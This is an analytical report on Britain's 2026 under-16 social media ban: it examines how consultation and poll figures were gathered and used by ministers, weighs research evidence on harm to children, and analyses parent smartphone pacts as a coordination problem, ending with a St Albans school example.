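| Parents who agree that the minimum age should be at least 16 | 76% | 91% |
| Parents who strongly agree | 47% | 82% |
| Parents of 10- to 15-year-olds who think the benefits outweigh the risks for their child | 42% | 11% |
| Parents who rank a blanket ban first among three options | 16% | 63% |
| People aged 10–21 who support a full ban for under-16s | 29% | 19% |
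| People aged 10–21 who would let under-16s use some platforms | 48% | 47% |
| People aged 10–21 who would let under-16s use all platforms | 19% | 34% |

The panel results support the claim that most parents wanted a limit of 16. The open survey exaggerated the strength of their views more than anything else. It also gave a misleading picture of parents' experience, since more parents on the panel agreed than disagreed that social media did their own child more good than harm.

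Among young people, the open survey erred in the other direction and understated support for a ban. On the panel, 40% of those aged 16 to 21, who would keep their accounts, supported a full ban, compared with 17% of those aged 13 to 15. The young people who answered the open survey were older on average, so on age alone about a third of them should have supported a ban. Only 19% did, although SFC had asked supporters to get their children to respond. Young opponents of a ban were probably keener to answer than young supporters.

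### Support when there is a choice

Parents' support for an age limit of 16 falls when a question offers alternatives. When Savanta asked the panel whether the legal minimum should be lower, 54% of parents stayed with 16 and 41% chose a younger age. When asked to rank three approaches, 44% ranked a minimum age for the riskiest functions first, 31% time limits such as curfews, and 16% a blanket ban.

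A YouGov poll for IPPR (2026), a think tank that favours a ban, found more support for one. It surveyed 2,058 British adults in the week before Starmer's announcement. Parents of under-16s preferred a ban to tighter regulation by 54% to 36%, and adults overall did so by 44% to 39%.

The difference between 16% and 54% is probably mostly due to the questions. YouGov's alternative to a ban was making companies remove harmful content and features. Savanta offered two milder alternatives, one of which was itself an age limit, so a parent who mainly wanted to keep strangers away from a 12-year-old had a better option than a ban. Savanta also included parents of children up to 21. Most parents would apparently accept a ban, but far fewer would insist on one if they could have other restrictions.

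The 33,141 campaign emails also don't show demand for a full ban. DSIT printed their text without naming the organiser. Each email thanked the government for promising "age or functionality based restrictions" and asked it to "raise the age for harmful social media features to 16", listing features such as livestreaming, location sharing, infinite scrolling and algorithmic content. It also endorsed *A Joint Statement of Principles for Furthering the Protection of Children Online* (2026), which would make companies prove that their services are safe before offering them to children. According to the email, 41 children's organisations, including the NSPCC and Parentkind, and 27 bereaved parents had signed that statement. A government could have met every request in the email by regulating features, as the safer-design groups wanted.

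### How ministers used the figures

Kendall first cited the consultation two days after it closed, telling the Sunday Mirror that nine in ten parents backed Australian-style restrictions, as The Independent's *Nine in 10 parents back social media ban for children* (2026) reports. Her department published the data behind her claim on 1 June, in *Parental support for a social media minimum age of 16* (2026). The data came from 9,499 parents who had filled in the long questionnaire and chosen to answer its chapter on restrictions. Of these, 89% wanted a legal minimum age. The questionnaire asked only that group about an age of 16, and 96% of them agreed with it. Support for 16 among all 9,499 parents was therefore 85%, though the sample was self-selected.

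News coverage then overstated the results further. AdNews' *The UK will ban under-16s from social media* (2026) reports that 89% of parents "strongly supported" a legal minimum age, although the question only let them answer yes, no or don't know.

When Kendall announced the ban to MPs on 15 June, she had the results of the larger parents' survey, in which 91% agreed with a minimum age of 16. Hansard's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* (2026) records her saying that nine in ten parents in the consultation wanted an outright ban, "as did" three-quarters of those in the representative survey and 113,000 parents who had signed SFC's petition. To her credit, she included the representative survey's lower figure. But she treated three different counts as if they all measured support for an outright ban. The petition, Smartphone Free Childhood's *Protect our kids*, asked Starmer to "raise the age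 on harmful social media to 16", and SFC had described its signatories as people, not specifically as parents.

She also told MPs that 14,000 children had replied. Nearly two-thirds were members of Savanta's panel, and most of the 14,000 were aged 16 to 21.

DSIT concluded that the consultation showed "overwhelming public demand for action", although its own evidence summary said that a consultation does not measure public support. DSIT added that two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should be kept off at least some platforms. This matches the open survey, where 19% wanted a full ban and 47% would allow some platforms. On the representative panel, the figure was higher, at 77%. Those who would allow only some platforms can be counted on either side. On the same panel, 67% thought under-16s should be able to use at least some platforms, so an opponent of the ban could also have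 claimed the support of two-thirds of young people.

Ian Russell accused Starmer of "cherry picking" the information behind his decision, according to STV News' *Starmer announces full social media ban for under-16s*. The charge is too strong when applied to parents' support, since Kendall cited the panel. It is fairer about what she left out, especially how few parents on the panel put a ban first. Savanta had recommended basing any final decision on a later version of its report, which would include a survey of teachers and seven discussion events with young people. DSIT published the earlier version on the day Starmer announced the ban, though ministers may have seen some of the later results privately.

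Holyrood's *UK will ban social media access for under-16s, Starmer confirms* reports that Starmer named the consultation among his reasons for the ban. He almost certainly knew already that most parents wanted restrictions, since his government had promised some in April. But the consultation gave him a large number to quote, which campaigners had worked hard to increase.

### What a signature is worth

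Easier actions attract more people but reveal less about each of them. A post on the parents' forum Mumsnet, *Back 16+ social media ban in 15 secs* (January 2026), promoted a template email to MPs from Smartphone Free Childhood (SFC). SFC says 250,000 people sent such emails. Its petition, which takes about 30 seconds to sign, drew 113,000 signatures. The government's parents' survey took ten minutes, and 39,116 people completed it, including many who may have had nothing to do with SFC. SFC told its supporters that personal letters matter most, and an MP who receives one knows that the writer would probably remember the issue at an election.

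Petition counts also depend heavily on who is promoting the petition. One on parliament's website, *Ban social media for under-16s to protect children*, asked for much the same thing as SFC's and had 716 signatures. Another on the same site had 132,000 in 2025. Public opinion can't explain such a gap. *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street* (2013), a study of an earlier government petition site, found that petitions tended to succeed quickly or not at all. It suggests that the first day matters because people spread a petition through their online networks, and because visitors are more willing to sign if they can see that many others have. The site may also have contributed by making new petitions easier to find. An organisation with a mailing list and local groups can supply the early burst of signatures that most petitions never get.

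### Whether opinion led the Australian government

YouGov's *Support for under-16 social media ban soars to 77% among Australians* reports that support rose from 61% in August 2024 to 77% in November. Albanese publicly promised a law in September, between the two polls. Most Australians therefore already wanted a ban when he promised one, but support grew considerably afterwards.

The two polls may not be strictly comparable. In August YouGov (2024) asked about banning social media for "Australians 16 or under", which includes 16-year-olds, whereas the November figure was for under-16s. This difference could account for some of the increase. Albanese's promise could account for more of it, because voters often take their view of an unfamiliar policy from the party they support, and by November both main parties backed the ban. News Corp was also still campaigning. It had begun in May, so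 even the August poll can't show what Australians thought before the campaign.

The ban did not bring Albanese an obvious electoral reward at first. Beaumont (2024) reports in *Under-16 social media ban supported by 77% as economic sentiment lifts* that the November poll of 1,515 people had his party and the opposition tied 50–50, as in September. But by matching Dutton's promise, Albanese may have stopped the opposition from gaining.

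Support for Australia's social media ban for children was still high when the law took effect in December 2025. Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids* reports that 79% of 1,598 adults surveyed were in favour. Even among those aged 18 to 24, 72% supported it.

Support for an Australia-style social media ban was as high in Germany as in Australia, though Germany was not about to pass one. A YouGov survey of about 2,000 people in Germany in November 2024 found 77% in favour, according to a summary of DW's *Most in Germany want Australia-style social media ban* (2024). High public support is common, so it can't by itself explain why Australia legislated first. It may have mattered more because a government that expects voters to approve can act on other motives.

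### Identity checks and enforcement

Americans also support restrictions, but support falls as the restrictions become more demanding. In a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2023, 81% of adults supported requiring parental consent before a minor could open an account. A smaller share, 71%, supported making users verify their age, which would affect adults as well. Fewer teenagers supported either measure, and more of them supported age checks (56%) than parental consent (46%). In June 2025 Pew found that 74% of adults supported banning phones during lessons in middle and high schools, but 44% supported banning them all day.

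In Britain, 81% of parents on Savanta's panel supported more frequent age checks for adults if these made children safer online. The question mentions this benefit but no drawbacks, so the result probably overstates how many would willingly show a passport to use Instagram. When Savanta asked people aged 16 to 21 what would happen if websites had to check ages, 38% of the panel and 78% of those in the open survey expected that some children would have to share private information such as identity documents. A better test would randomly assign half of a sample to a version of the parents' question that mentions documents or face scans, and compare the answers.

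In the poll for IPPR, 15% of adults trusted ministers to decide which platforms are suitable for children, while 49% trusted an independent regulator and 51% trusted parents. Under the British rules, ministers set the test and Ofcom publishes the list of platforms, which is closer to this preference than having ministers draw up the list themselves.

Doubts about enforcement don't seem to stop people from supporting a ban. Watson (2025), in *Australians back under-16 social media ban but doubt efficacy*, reports a survey of over 800 parents, teachers and young people in which 73% favoured the ban and 74% doubted it would work. Mathur (2026), in *Social media ban falls flat but parents urge government to fix it*, reports an April 2026 survey by the technology site EFTM in which nearly two-thirds of parents called the ban completely ineffective but wanted the government to fix it. A technology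 site's own survey is weak evidence about parents in general. Many supporters may see a ban as a statement of what is normal, which is also how Kendall defended hers, and they could support it on those grounds without believing that every child will obey.

### Experiments on what moves parents to act

Unlike polls, experiments can show which messages lead worried parents to act, if researchers show a message to a random half of the participants and then give everyone a chance to act. Morando, Sen and Suteau (2024), in *Empowering Parents in the Digital Age*, registered such an experiment with about 1,600 parents. Half would read about threats such as cyberbullying and addiction, and then all would be asked whether they would sign a petition to regulate children's social media or donate to a digital-safety charity. The researchers hypothesized, among other things, that parents hold back because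 each feels alone in worrying, which is close to Haidt's account of the trap parents are in. The design doesn't test that idea separately. *Activating Change*, an online experiment on health-sector fraud with nearly 2,000 Indian men, shows how to do so. Some participants learned about the problem, some learned how willing other people were to act, and some learned both.

Morando and colleagues (2025) planned a second trial of about 700 parents, half of whom would receive four weeks of WhatsApp advice on parental controls, talking to children and setting an example. The researchers report "preliminary evidence" that the advice made parents more willing to change their own behaviour, especially how they talk to their children. They have not reported in the trial registry whether it made parents more likely to sign or donate.

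The third trial repeats the test with 1,600 British parents of children aged 10 to 15, half of whom watch a short video of the same advice. Morando and colleagues (2026) then measure whether each parent signs a real petition to parliament, offered in versions with and without a full ban, and how much of a possible £10 prize the parent would give to charity. A second survey a month later would check whether any effects last, though the researchers expect only about 400 parents to complete it. They planned to finish by September 2026 but have posted no results.

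Real signatures and money are better measures than stated intentions. But the video teaches parents to manage social media at home, and those who come away feeling they can cope could be less likely to demand a law. The researchers also moved the start from 26 May to 28 June, and Starmer announced the ban in between. Parents may not bother to sign a petition for something the government has already promised, so few signatures would not necessarily mean they opposed the ban.

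## What studies show about harm to children

Most parents want restrictions, but a large majority can still be wrong about what is harming children. Researchers have argued about this for years. The argument is hard to follow because campaigners often merge three claims that need different evidence:

- Social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health that began in the early 2010s.
- Particular features or contacts harm some children.
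- Keeping children off the platforms will improve their lives.

People can believe that social media harms children and still oppose a ban, as Ian Russell does, though he is sure that what his daughter Molly saw on social media harmed her.

Haidt separates the claims more carefully in his academic work than the campaigns do. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, distinguish the "product safety question", whether platforms are safe for teenagers now, from the "historical trends question", whether they were a major cause of the rise in depression and anxiety. They conclude that the platforms are clearly unsafe and were probably a major cause of the rise, though they admit the historical question is harder. Their best-known critics are the psychologists Amy Orben at Cambridge, Andrew Przybylski at Oxford and Candice Odgers, who reviewed *The Anxious Generation* for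 *Nature*.

### Small correlations and doubled risks

Thousands of studies have asked young people how much they use social media and how they feel, then calculated the correlation. The correlation coefficient, r, is 0 if two measures have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise together perfectly. In 2022 Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found an r of 0.01 between social media use and wellbeing, which is practically zero. Haidt and Rausch object that this figure blends depression with much broader measures. Hancock's review found 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. A larger review, of 143 studies and 1.09 million adolescents, also found a small association, according to The Mental Elf, a site that summarises mental health research.

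In 2019, Orben and Przybylski calculated that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing, which became the sceptics' most famous figure. The association was about as small as the one for eating potatoes. Haidt and Rausch prefer to compare heavy users with light ones. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys were in the heavy group.

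These descriptions are compatible, because a small correlation can produce a large difference between the heaviest and lightest users. Suppose that 15% of teenagers are depressed and that symptoms and hours of use both follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.13 between the two would explain less than 2% of the variation in symptoms, but nearly 20% of the heaviest-using fifth would be depressed, compared with 11% of the lightest-using fifth. Much of the disagreement over whether the association is "small" is therefore about which measure matters for policy.

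The more important question is what causes the association. *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, a UK government evidence review, lists the usual explanations. Social media may make teenagers unhappy, unhappy teenagers may use it more, or something else, such as poverty, parenting or genes, may affect both. The review rated only one of seven earlier reviews as high quality. *The Case Against Social Media*, published on Haidt's newsletter site After Babel, criticizes Mark Zuckerberg for relying on this uncertainty.

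Studies that follow the same children over time can show which change came first. Odgers wrote in *Nature* that such studies suggest troubled teenagers use platforms more, not that platforms cause the trouble. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support this, and they cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. Newer results have not ended the argument. A University of Manchester study found no sign that time on social media predicted later symptoms in girls or boys, and Cheng and Humphrey (2026), in *New large study finds little evidence*, conclude from it that the simple story of cause and effect is wrong. The journalist Mathew Ingram, in *Social media and teen mental health*, describes another study in which boys who used no social media were at greater risk by late adolescence than heavy users. Those boys may already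 have been isolated, so staying off social media may not have caused their higher risk. Even when a study shows which change came first, a third factor may have caused both, such as a divorce that first leads a child to use her phone more and later makes her depressed.

### Trials of cutting down

Randomised trials deal with this problem because chance decides who cuts down. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants. People who cut down or quit improved by 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) on depression, 0.28 on anxiety and 0.22 on wellbeing. The depression result means that the average person who cut down had fewer symptoms than about 58% of those who carried on.

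The psychologist Chris Ferguson had earlier pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088, too small to distinguish from zero. He concluded that the trials undermined the case for a causal effect. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions* (2025), a reply in the same journal, reanalysed his data and found a benefit of 0.156 in trials that lasted at least a week, while shorter ones made people feel worse. A fair criticism of this reply is that dividing up trials after seeing their results makes it easier to find a pattern. But Ferguson's margin of error runs from −0.018 to 0.197, which includes the 0.19 that Burnell and colleagues found for depression. The reviews' numbers differ less than the conclusions people draw from them. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025), which pools ten trials with 1,491 participants, also found a benefit.

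The trials have other weaknesses. Participants know whether they have quit, and many will have heard that quitting should make them feel better. All 32 trials in the review by Burnell and colleagues enrolled college students or other adults, with an average age of 23. Students are easy for universities to recruit, while a trial with children needs their parents' consent and the cooperation of a group that uses social media constantly. Some trials studied people more like those campaigners worry about. In one, 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 either limited themselves to an hour of social media a day for three weeks or carried on as usual, and those who cut down became less depressed and anxious. Dusana Dorjee, a psychologist at the University of York, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about a Danish trial in which families cut children's screen time to under three hours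 a week. The children had fewer emotional difficulties after two weeks. That trial covered screens of all kinds, so it cannot show what social media contributed.

Haidt and Rausch use the trials to estimate what would happen if young people cut down everywhere. They take a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 of a standard deviation, the share below 41 would fall by about a third, from about 7.7% to 5%. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate depends on everyone, including people close to the threshold, gaining as much as the volunteers did on average in the short term, which the trials don't show.

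### Whole groups and single users

Haidt and Rausch also argue that the trials miss most of the harm, because when a class moves its social life onto Instagram, even a girl without an account loses the afternoons she used to spend with her friends. A girl who quits alone can also become lonelier, which Haidt describes as a trap. Economists led by Leonardo Bursztyn measured this trap among US college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram, but they were willing to pay to have most students, including themselves, quit together.

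*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) gives the fullest argument that small effects in these trials are weak evidence against the claim that social media caused the decline. Felton points out that the trials measure the effect of quitting for a few weeks, while Haidt's claim is about children joining and staying for years. A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may keep doing so after she deletes the app. A longer trial would not necessarily find a larger effect, because the benefits of quitting could fade as the novelty wears off. Trials also change one person's use and leave everyone else's as it was. Friends can still show a non-user what is online, low mood can spread between friends, and schools and clubs may come to assume that everyone has an account. Felton, who thanks Haidt and Rausch for comments on his drafts,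 does not claim that social media caused the decline.

The sceptics accept some of this. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, note that people on a social media "detox" still live among people who use it. But if trials of individuals cannot refute a claim about whole generations, they cannot confirm it either, and Haidt and Rausch rely on such trials for their estimate of a one-third fall in depression.

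A better test would assign whole groups of children to cut down together. *The IRL Trial*, an entry in the ISRCTN public register of trials, describes such a study of Bradford pupils aged 12 to 15, with anxiety as the main outcome. Orben leads it with Dan Lewer, a health researcher in Bradford. According to Yorkshire and Humber ARC's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford*, the trial will include 4,000 pupils, and an app will cap some pupils' daily use for six weeks from autumn 2026. The results will be more relevant to teenagers than anything in the earlier reviews, but six weeks is short, and most of the pupils have already used social media. A stronger design would also vary how many of a child's classmates cut down, to show whether the benefit grows with the size of the group.

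### Places that got connected first

Natural experiments test Haidt's claim more directly because they compare whole communities. Facebook opened to one US college after another between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared how students' mental health changed at colleges that had just got Facebook and at those still waiting for it. Symptoms of mental illness rose soon after it arrived. Any fixed differences between colleges that joined early and late would not explain a change that followed Facebook's arrival at each one.

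Other economists have used the spread of fast internet to study harm to children. Churchill and Johnson (2026), in *Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S.*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in broadband access went with a 9.3–16.5% rise in suicidal thoughts among teenagers. Girls were affected most and reported more cyberbullying and unhappiness with their bodies, while boys slept less. In Italy, researchers linked hospital records to the dates when towns got broadband and found more mental health diagnoses, especially among people exposed young, according to Columbia Business School. Haidt and Rausch cite similar findings from Germany, Spain and England.

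One study points the other way. *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing*, by Johnson and Persico, found that when the share of residents with broadband access in a US county rose by 10%, suicides there fell by about 1%. The benefit was concentrated among people aged 25 to 64, and the economists attribute it to more jobs and less poverty. Kathryn Johnson also co-wrote the study on teenagers. The two studies are compatible, because broadband can help parents find work and still keep their children up at night.

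These studies are the best evidence for harm across a whole population, but none isolates the effect of what campaigners want to restrict. Broadband also gives access to games, pornography and streamed films. Early Facebook's users were college students, and it had no phone app and, for most of the period studied, no news feed. The findings make it more likely that Instagram or TikTok harms 13-year-olds, but they don't measure how much.

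### What caused the decline

Young people's mental health has clearly worsened in many countries. *Smartphones and children's mental health* (Veramendi, 2026) reports that the share of 8- to 16-year-olds in England with a probable mental disorder rose from 12.5% in 2017 to 20.3% in 2023. Greater awareness might explain part of that rise, and the period includes the pandemic. But hospital admissions for self-harm among children aged 10 to 14 rose from 124 to 307 per 100,000 between 2011/12 and 2021/22, which is harder to attribute to awareness.

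The Princeton economist Janet Currie argues that the crisis in American children's mental health has no single cause. She writes that it goes back decades, and that youth suicide responds to gun laws and rises and falls at different times from other measures of mental health. Felton notes that teenage suicides in the US began rising around 2008, several years before most teenagers had smartphones. Other possible causes include recessions and changes in how doctors diagnose mental illness.

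To show that social media caused most of the decline, researchers would need to estimate how much it harms a typical teenager over several years and compare that with the size of the decline. Natural experiments could provide that estimate if they covered phones and social media in the 2010s. The evidence so far supports calling social media a plausible contributor, but not the stronger claim that removing it would undo the damage.

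### Features and contacts

The claim that particular experiences on social media harm some children has much stronger support. Haidt and Rausch say they know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents encounter sexual predators, violent videos or bullying on the platforms each year. While working at Instagram, Arturo Béjar surveyed more than 200,000 users, and 13% of those aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. A child's death after a sextortion scam is evidence of serious harm even if social media has no average effect on mood.

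There is less evidence about design. Britain's expert panel found little direct causal evidence linking any one feature to children's behaviour. Its subgroup on addiction was sceptical of the phrase "addictive by design", which is central to the American lawsuits, and preferred "persuasive" or "habit-forming". According to minutes published by the UK government, the panel thought "addiction" fits few everyday users but is powerful in court because it implies that companies are responsible.

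The companies could settle much of this with experiments, such as turning off autoplay for a random half of their users. The panel complained repeatedly that researchers cannot get the companies' data. DSIT said in June that it would consult later in 2026 on easier access. In a test Meta ran in 2020, users who left Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. Meta then stopped the project, and the public learned the result only through a lawsuit.

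### Would restriction help?

Even if a product is harmful, a ban may not be the best remedy. A ban works only if children leave the platforms, and what they do instead also matters. Like the safer-design groups, the expert panel worried that a ban could cut some children off from support and push others to different platforms. It also said that older teenagers might hide what they do. BMJ Group's *Smartphone bans alone fail to equip children for healthy use of technology* reports an argument by Victoria Goodyear and colleagues that smartphone bans are "stop gap solutions" that do little to teach children how to use technology well.

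Haidt suspects that most of the benefit of leaving social media comes from everyone leaving together. If he is right, a law that many children ignore will bring little of that benefit. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, found that more than 85% of under-16s in their sample were still using restricted platforms after three months, so we cannot yet learn from Australia's law what happens when a whole age group leaves.

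### The charge of moral panic

Orben gives the historical case for scepticism in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). American researchers in the 1940s worried that children were addicted to radio crime dramas, and politicians in the 1950s held hearings about comic books. She argues that with each new technology, politicians ask scientists for answers, scientists start almost from scratch, and a newer technology arrives before they have finished. Mansfield and others (2025) argue in a medical journal that studies of children and AI will repeat the mistakes made with social media unless researchers change their methods.

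Haidt and Rausch reply that parents in the 1950s were reacting to headlines, whereas parents today can see changes in their own children. This is not very convincing, because a mother who sees her son become withdrawn after he gets a phone at 12 is also watching him become a teenager. Young people's own testimony is a better reply. In a Harris Poll survey that Haidt and Rausch commissioned, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished TikTok had never existed, and 34% said the same of Instagram, but only 15% said so of YouTube. The answers would probably have differed less between platforms if respondents had only been repeating adults' alarm about screens.

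A history of false alarms makes a new alarm less likely to be right, but doesn't prove it wrong. Disproportion is one mark of a moral panic, and it has to be judged claim by claim. The alarm about strangers contacting children is in proportion to the evidence, but some campaigners blame phones for a generation's illness with more confidence than the evidence supports.

The argument from precaution is less affected by this uncertainty. Haidt and Rausch say that if they are wrong, the main drawback is that children wait until 16 for an account, but if their critics are wrong, delaying action will lead to millions of cases of illness and abuse. They therefore ask readers to apply the civil courts' standard, that a claim is more likely true than not. Their own reasoning supports an even lower standard. If p is the chance that social media does serious harm, B the harm a law would prevent in that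 case, and C the burden the law would place on children and everyone else, the law is worth having when p × B is greater than C, which can be true even when p is well below a half.

The case for a ban is weakest on whether children would comply and what they would lose. A law that few children obey prevents little harm, however dangerous the platforms are. For at least some children, a ban would also mean losing support, not only waiting longer to join. In a Pew Research Center survey, a majority of American teenagers said social media makes them feel more accepted or supported through tough times, and one young person told DSIT that it helps LGBTQ children who cannot come out to anyone in person. Because the evidence is uncertain, people can reasonably support or oppose a ban depending on how large they think these losses are.

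Official bodies have disagreed for similar reasons. In 2023 the US Surgeon General found too little evidence that social media was safe enough for children and called for limits on access. In 2024 the National Academies, which advise Congress on science, found too little evidence that it caused harm across the population and cautioned against strict age limits. The two bodies put the burden of proof on different sides. They also drew on different research. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found that these two reports and one by the American Psychological Association shared less than 1% of their sources.

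### What ministers did with the evidence

The British government openly took a precautionary approach. In the statement that accompanied the June announcement, DSIT conceded that nobody definitely knows whether excessive use causes poor mental health, but said, "If something looks like it could cause real harm, we will act." Because ministers were not relying on proof, the doubts of the expert panel and of the academics who had spoken to MPs did not stop them. They cited parents' support, the concerns of police and doctors, and the companies' failure to act.

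The timing also suggests that research was not decisive. The panel had less than six weeks before the announcement. Orben was a member, according to the UK government's *Register of interests for the members of the Expert Panel* (2026), and her Bradford trial had not begun. DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) came out a month after the announcement. In that study, teenagers in 309 families tried a curfew, a 15-minute daily limit or no social media at all. The researchers interviewed families before and after, which can show whether a restriction is bearable but not whether it improves mental health. The government nevertheless said the results supported its ban, according to MLex's *Teens less stressed, focus more in school when off social media* (2026).

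Research may have had more influence on the details. When DSIT proposed the overnight block for 16- and 17-year-olds in July, it cited several studies linking heavy screen use to shorter and poorer sleep. Disrupting sleep is one of the few ways that researchers on both sides of the debate think screen use could plausibly harm children.

Australia's parliament also went ahead with its social media restrictions despite many researchers' objections, and Barnes and colleagues describe the policy as consistent with the precautionary principle. Haidt's side had better access to political leaders. UnHerd's *The case against social media bans* (2026), which disagrees with him, says he has met leaders from Britain, France, Indonesia and the EU to discuss bans. His message was also easier for ministers to use, because Orben and Przybylski's message that the evidence was uncertain did not give ministers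 an answer for bereaved parents.

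## The parent pact: how it works and what it has done

Trials in which one person cuts down can't show what happens when a whole class changes together. A parent pact is a way to bring that about without a law. The largest is the one that Smartphone Free Childhood (SFC) launched in September 2024, with its minimum age of 14 for smartphones. An American equivalent, Wait Until 8th, asks families to hold off until eighth grade, at 13 or 14, according to National Elf Service's *Should we wait until age 13 before giving our kids a smartphone?*

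### Why nobody goes first

Suppose a parent thinks delaying her child's smartphone would make the family better off by 4 units, but being left out would harm the child by 10 × s units, where s is the share of classmates who have phones. The net benefit of delaying is then 4 − 10s. She therefore delays only if s is below 0.4, which means more than 60% of the classmates must be delaying too.

In a class of 30 such families, a parent who holds out alone gets 4 − 10 = −6, so she buys the phone. Everyone else does the same, and each family ends up with 0, when each would have had 4 if all 30 had delayed. Even if five families privately agreed to delay, each would get −4.6, because 25 of the other 29 children would still have phones. Delaying is better than buying only if at least 19 families do it.

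Joint delay would be just as stable once it existed, since a parent who abandoned it would lose 4 and spare her child no isolation. The same parents with the same wishes can end up in either situation, depending on what they expect each other to do.

A visible pledge changes what parents expect. A parent who assumes that nine in ten classmates will have phones values delay at 4 − 9 = −5. Suppose she sees that 12 of the other 29 families have signed, and guesses that half of the rest will follow. She now expects about 30% of classmates to have phones, so delaying is worth about 1. She signs, though her opinion of smartphones has not changed, and the next parent sees a longer list. The signatures have to come from the same school year, because promises from parents of younger children give her no information about who will be in her daughter's class chat.

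This works only if parents believe the signatures, but SFC's pledge carries no penalty for breaking it. The Star's *The UK government wouldn't ban phones in schools. These parents stepped up* reports that signers promise to wait "until at least the end of Year 9", when children are 13 or 14. SFC's organisers told Veramendi that parents sign more to give other families evidence than to bind themselves. A pledge that took effect only once 19 families had signed would remove the risk of going first, but SFC's pledge has no such condition.

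Smartphone Free Childhood tells parents in its handbook for organisers, *Building momentum in your school*, that 25% of a class is often enough to ease the pressure. The claim relies on experiments by the social scientist Damon Centola, in which a group of about a quarter could suddenly win over the rest while slightly smaller groups failed. In the invented class, a quarter would fall well short, because delaying would still be worth 4 − 7.5 = −3.5. The pact would attract only parents who value delay at more than 7.5, and it would keep growing only if there were enough of them to bring in the next group. A quarter might be enough in real life if children care only about their close friends' phones, or if many parents delay without signing.

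### What students would pay to leave together

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, using real money, with more than 1,000 American college students. According to the researchers' policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), they asked students how much they would need to be paid to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

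Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while everyone else stayed on the apps. (The TikTok figure was $59 in an earlier version of the study.) They wanted less, $39 and $37, when the other participants at their university were being asked to leave too. Users would pay an average of $24 to have all the participants, including themselves, leave TikTok together, and $6 for Instagram.

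These answers are consistent, and the gap between them gives the size of the trap. A student who needs $55 to quit TikTok by herself but would pay $24 for everyone to quit considers being off it alone $79 worse than being off it with everyone else. For Instagram the gap is $53. These gaps are the real counterpart of the isolation cost in the invented class.

The evidence is weaker on how many students are in the trap. By the money measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would rather the app disappeared from campus. Asked directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, so the two measures rank the apps in opposite order. Among users who wished an app away, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5% wished away Maps, the comparison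 app.

All the students were 18 or older, and Bursztyn and colleagues accept that children's preferences may differ. They suggest that children may fear missing out more than adults do, which would make the trap worse for them. But the students were deciding about their own use of an app, and parents have to decide whether a child should have a phone, which has other uses. Some parents at a London school told its head that phones gave their children independence and a way to call in an emergency. The experiment makes it plausible that parents are stuck in the same way, but it can't show how many are. Some of the researchers also founded a company, Nomo, that organises group breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in voluntary coordination.

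### Who signs, and where pacts stall

SFC's handbook sets out six steps. An organiser finds one or two like-minded parents, raises the subject in class chat groups, talks to the head teacher, surveys the parents, holds a meeting and then launches the pact. This order lets parents find out how many others agree before they commit themselves.

Sign-ups came quickly and then slowed. By SFC's count, more than 130,000 parents signed in the first six months, and the total had reached about 165,000 by early 2026, an average of about 11 parents in each of 15,600 schools. Veramendi obtained figures for each school up to June 2026. Of 14,260 state primary schools in England, about 40% had no signatures. Among schools with any, the median share of families who had signed was 2%. Only 329 of the 14,260 schools (2.3%) reached a fifth of families. Signatures may be concentrated in one year group, which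 the school totals would hide, but in most schools too few parents have signed to change what anyone expects.

Many attempts to start a pact fail. SFC's organisers say that success depends less on the school's policy than on having at least one determined parent, and that campaigns stall when other parents feel judged by the organiser. Teachers are often reluctant to tell uninterested parents what to do. In St Albans, where the heads of 33 primary schools wrote jointly to parents in May 2024, sign-ups by June 2026 ranged from about 40% of families at Alban City School to none at two other primaries. The median was 11%, compared with under 5% in part of Cambridge where 13 heads had made a similar appeal, and 2.4% in Hertfordshire outside its pledge towns. A head teacher's letter seems to help, but a pact still needs determined parents.

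Pacts have also spread mainly among better-off families. In schools where at least a fifth of families signed, 10.5% of pupils were eligible for free school meals, compared with 26% in schools where fewer than 5% signed. Parents with spare time and an active class chat will find a pact easier to organise, and a child's phone may matter more to a parent who works shifts. If pacts improve children's mental health, they are currently doing so where children already have less recorded need.

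### Cunningham Hill

The best-known success is Cunningham Hill Junior School in St Albans. In the year before the heads' letter, 75% of its Year 6 pupils, aged 10 and 11, had smartphones. The share fell to 12% in the next Year 6 and 3% in the one after, according to press reports and the head teacher, whom Veramendi interviewed. The national figure at that age was 73%. Bancroft (2025), in *When we saw how damaging social media was for our pupils*, gives the first fall as 68% to 7%. Each year's figure covers different children, so the school mostly persuaded parents not to buy a first phone, which is easier than taking one away.

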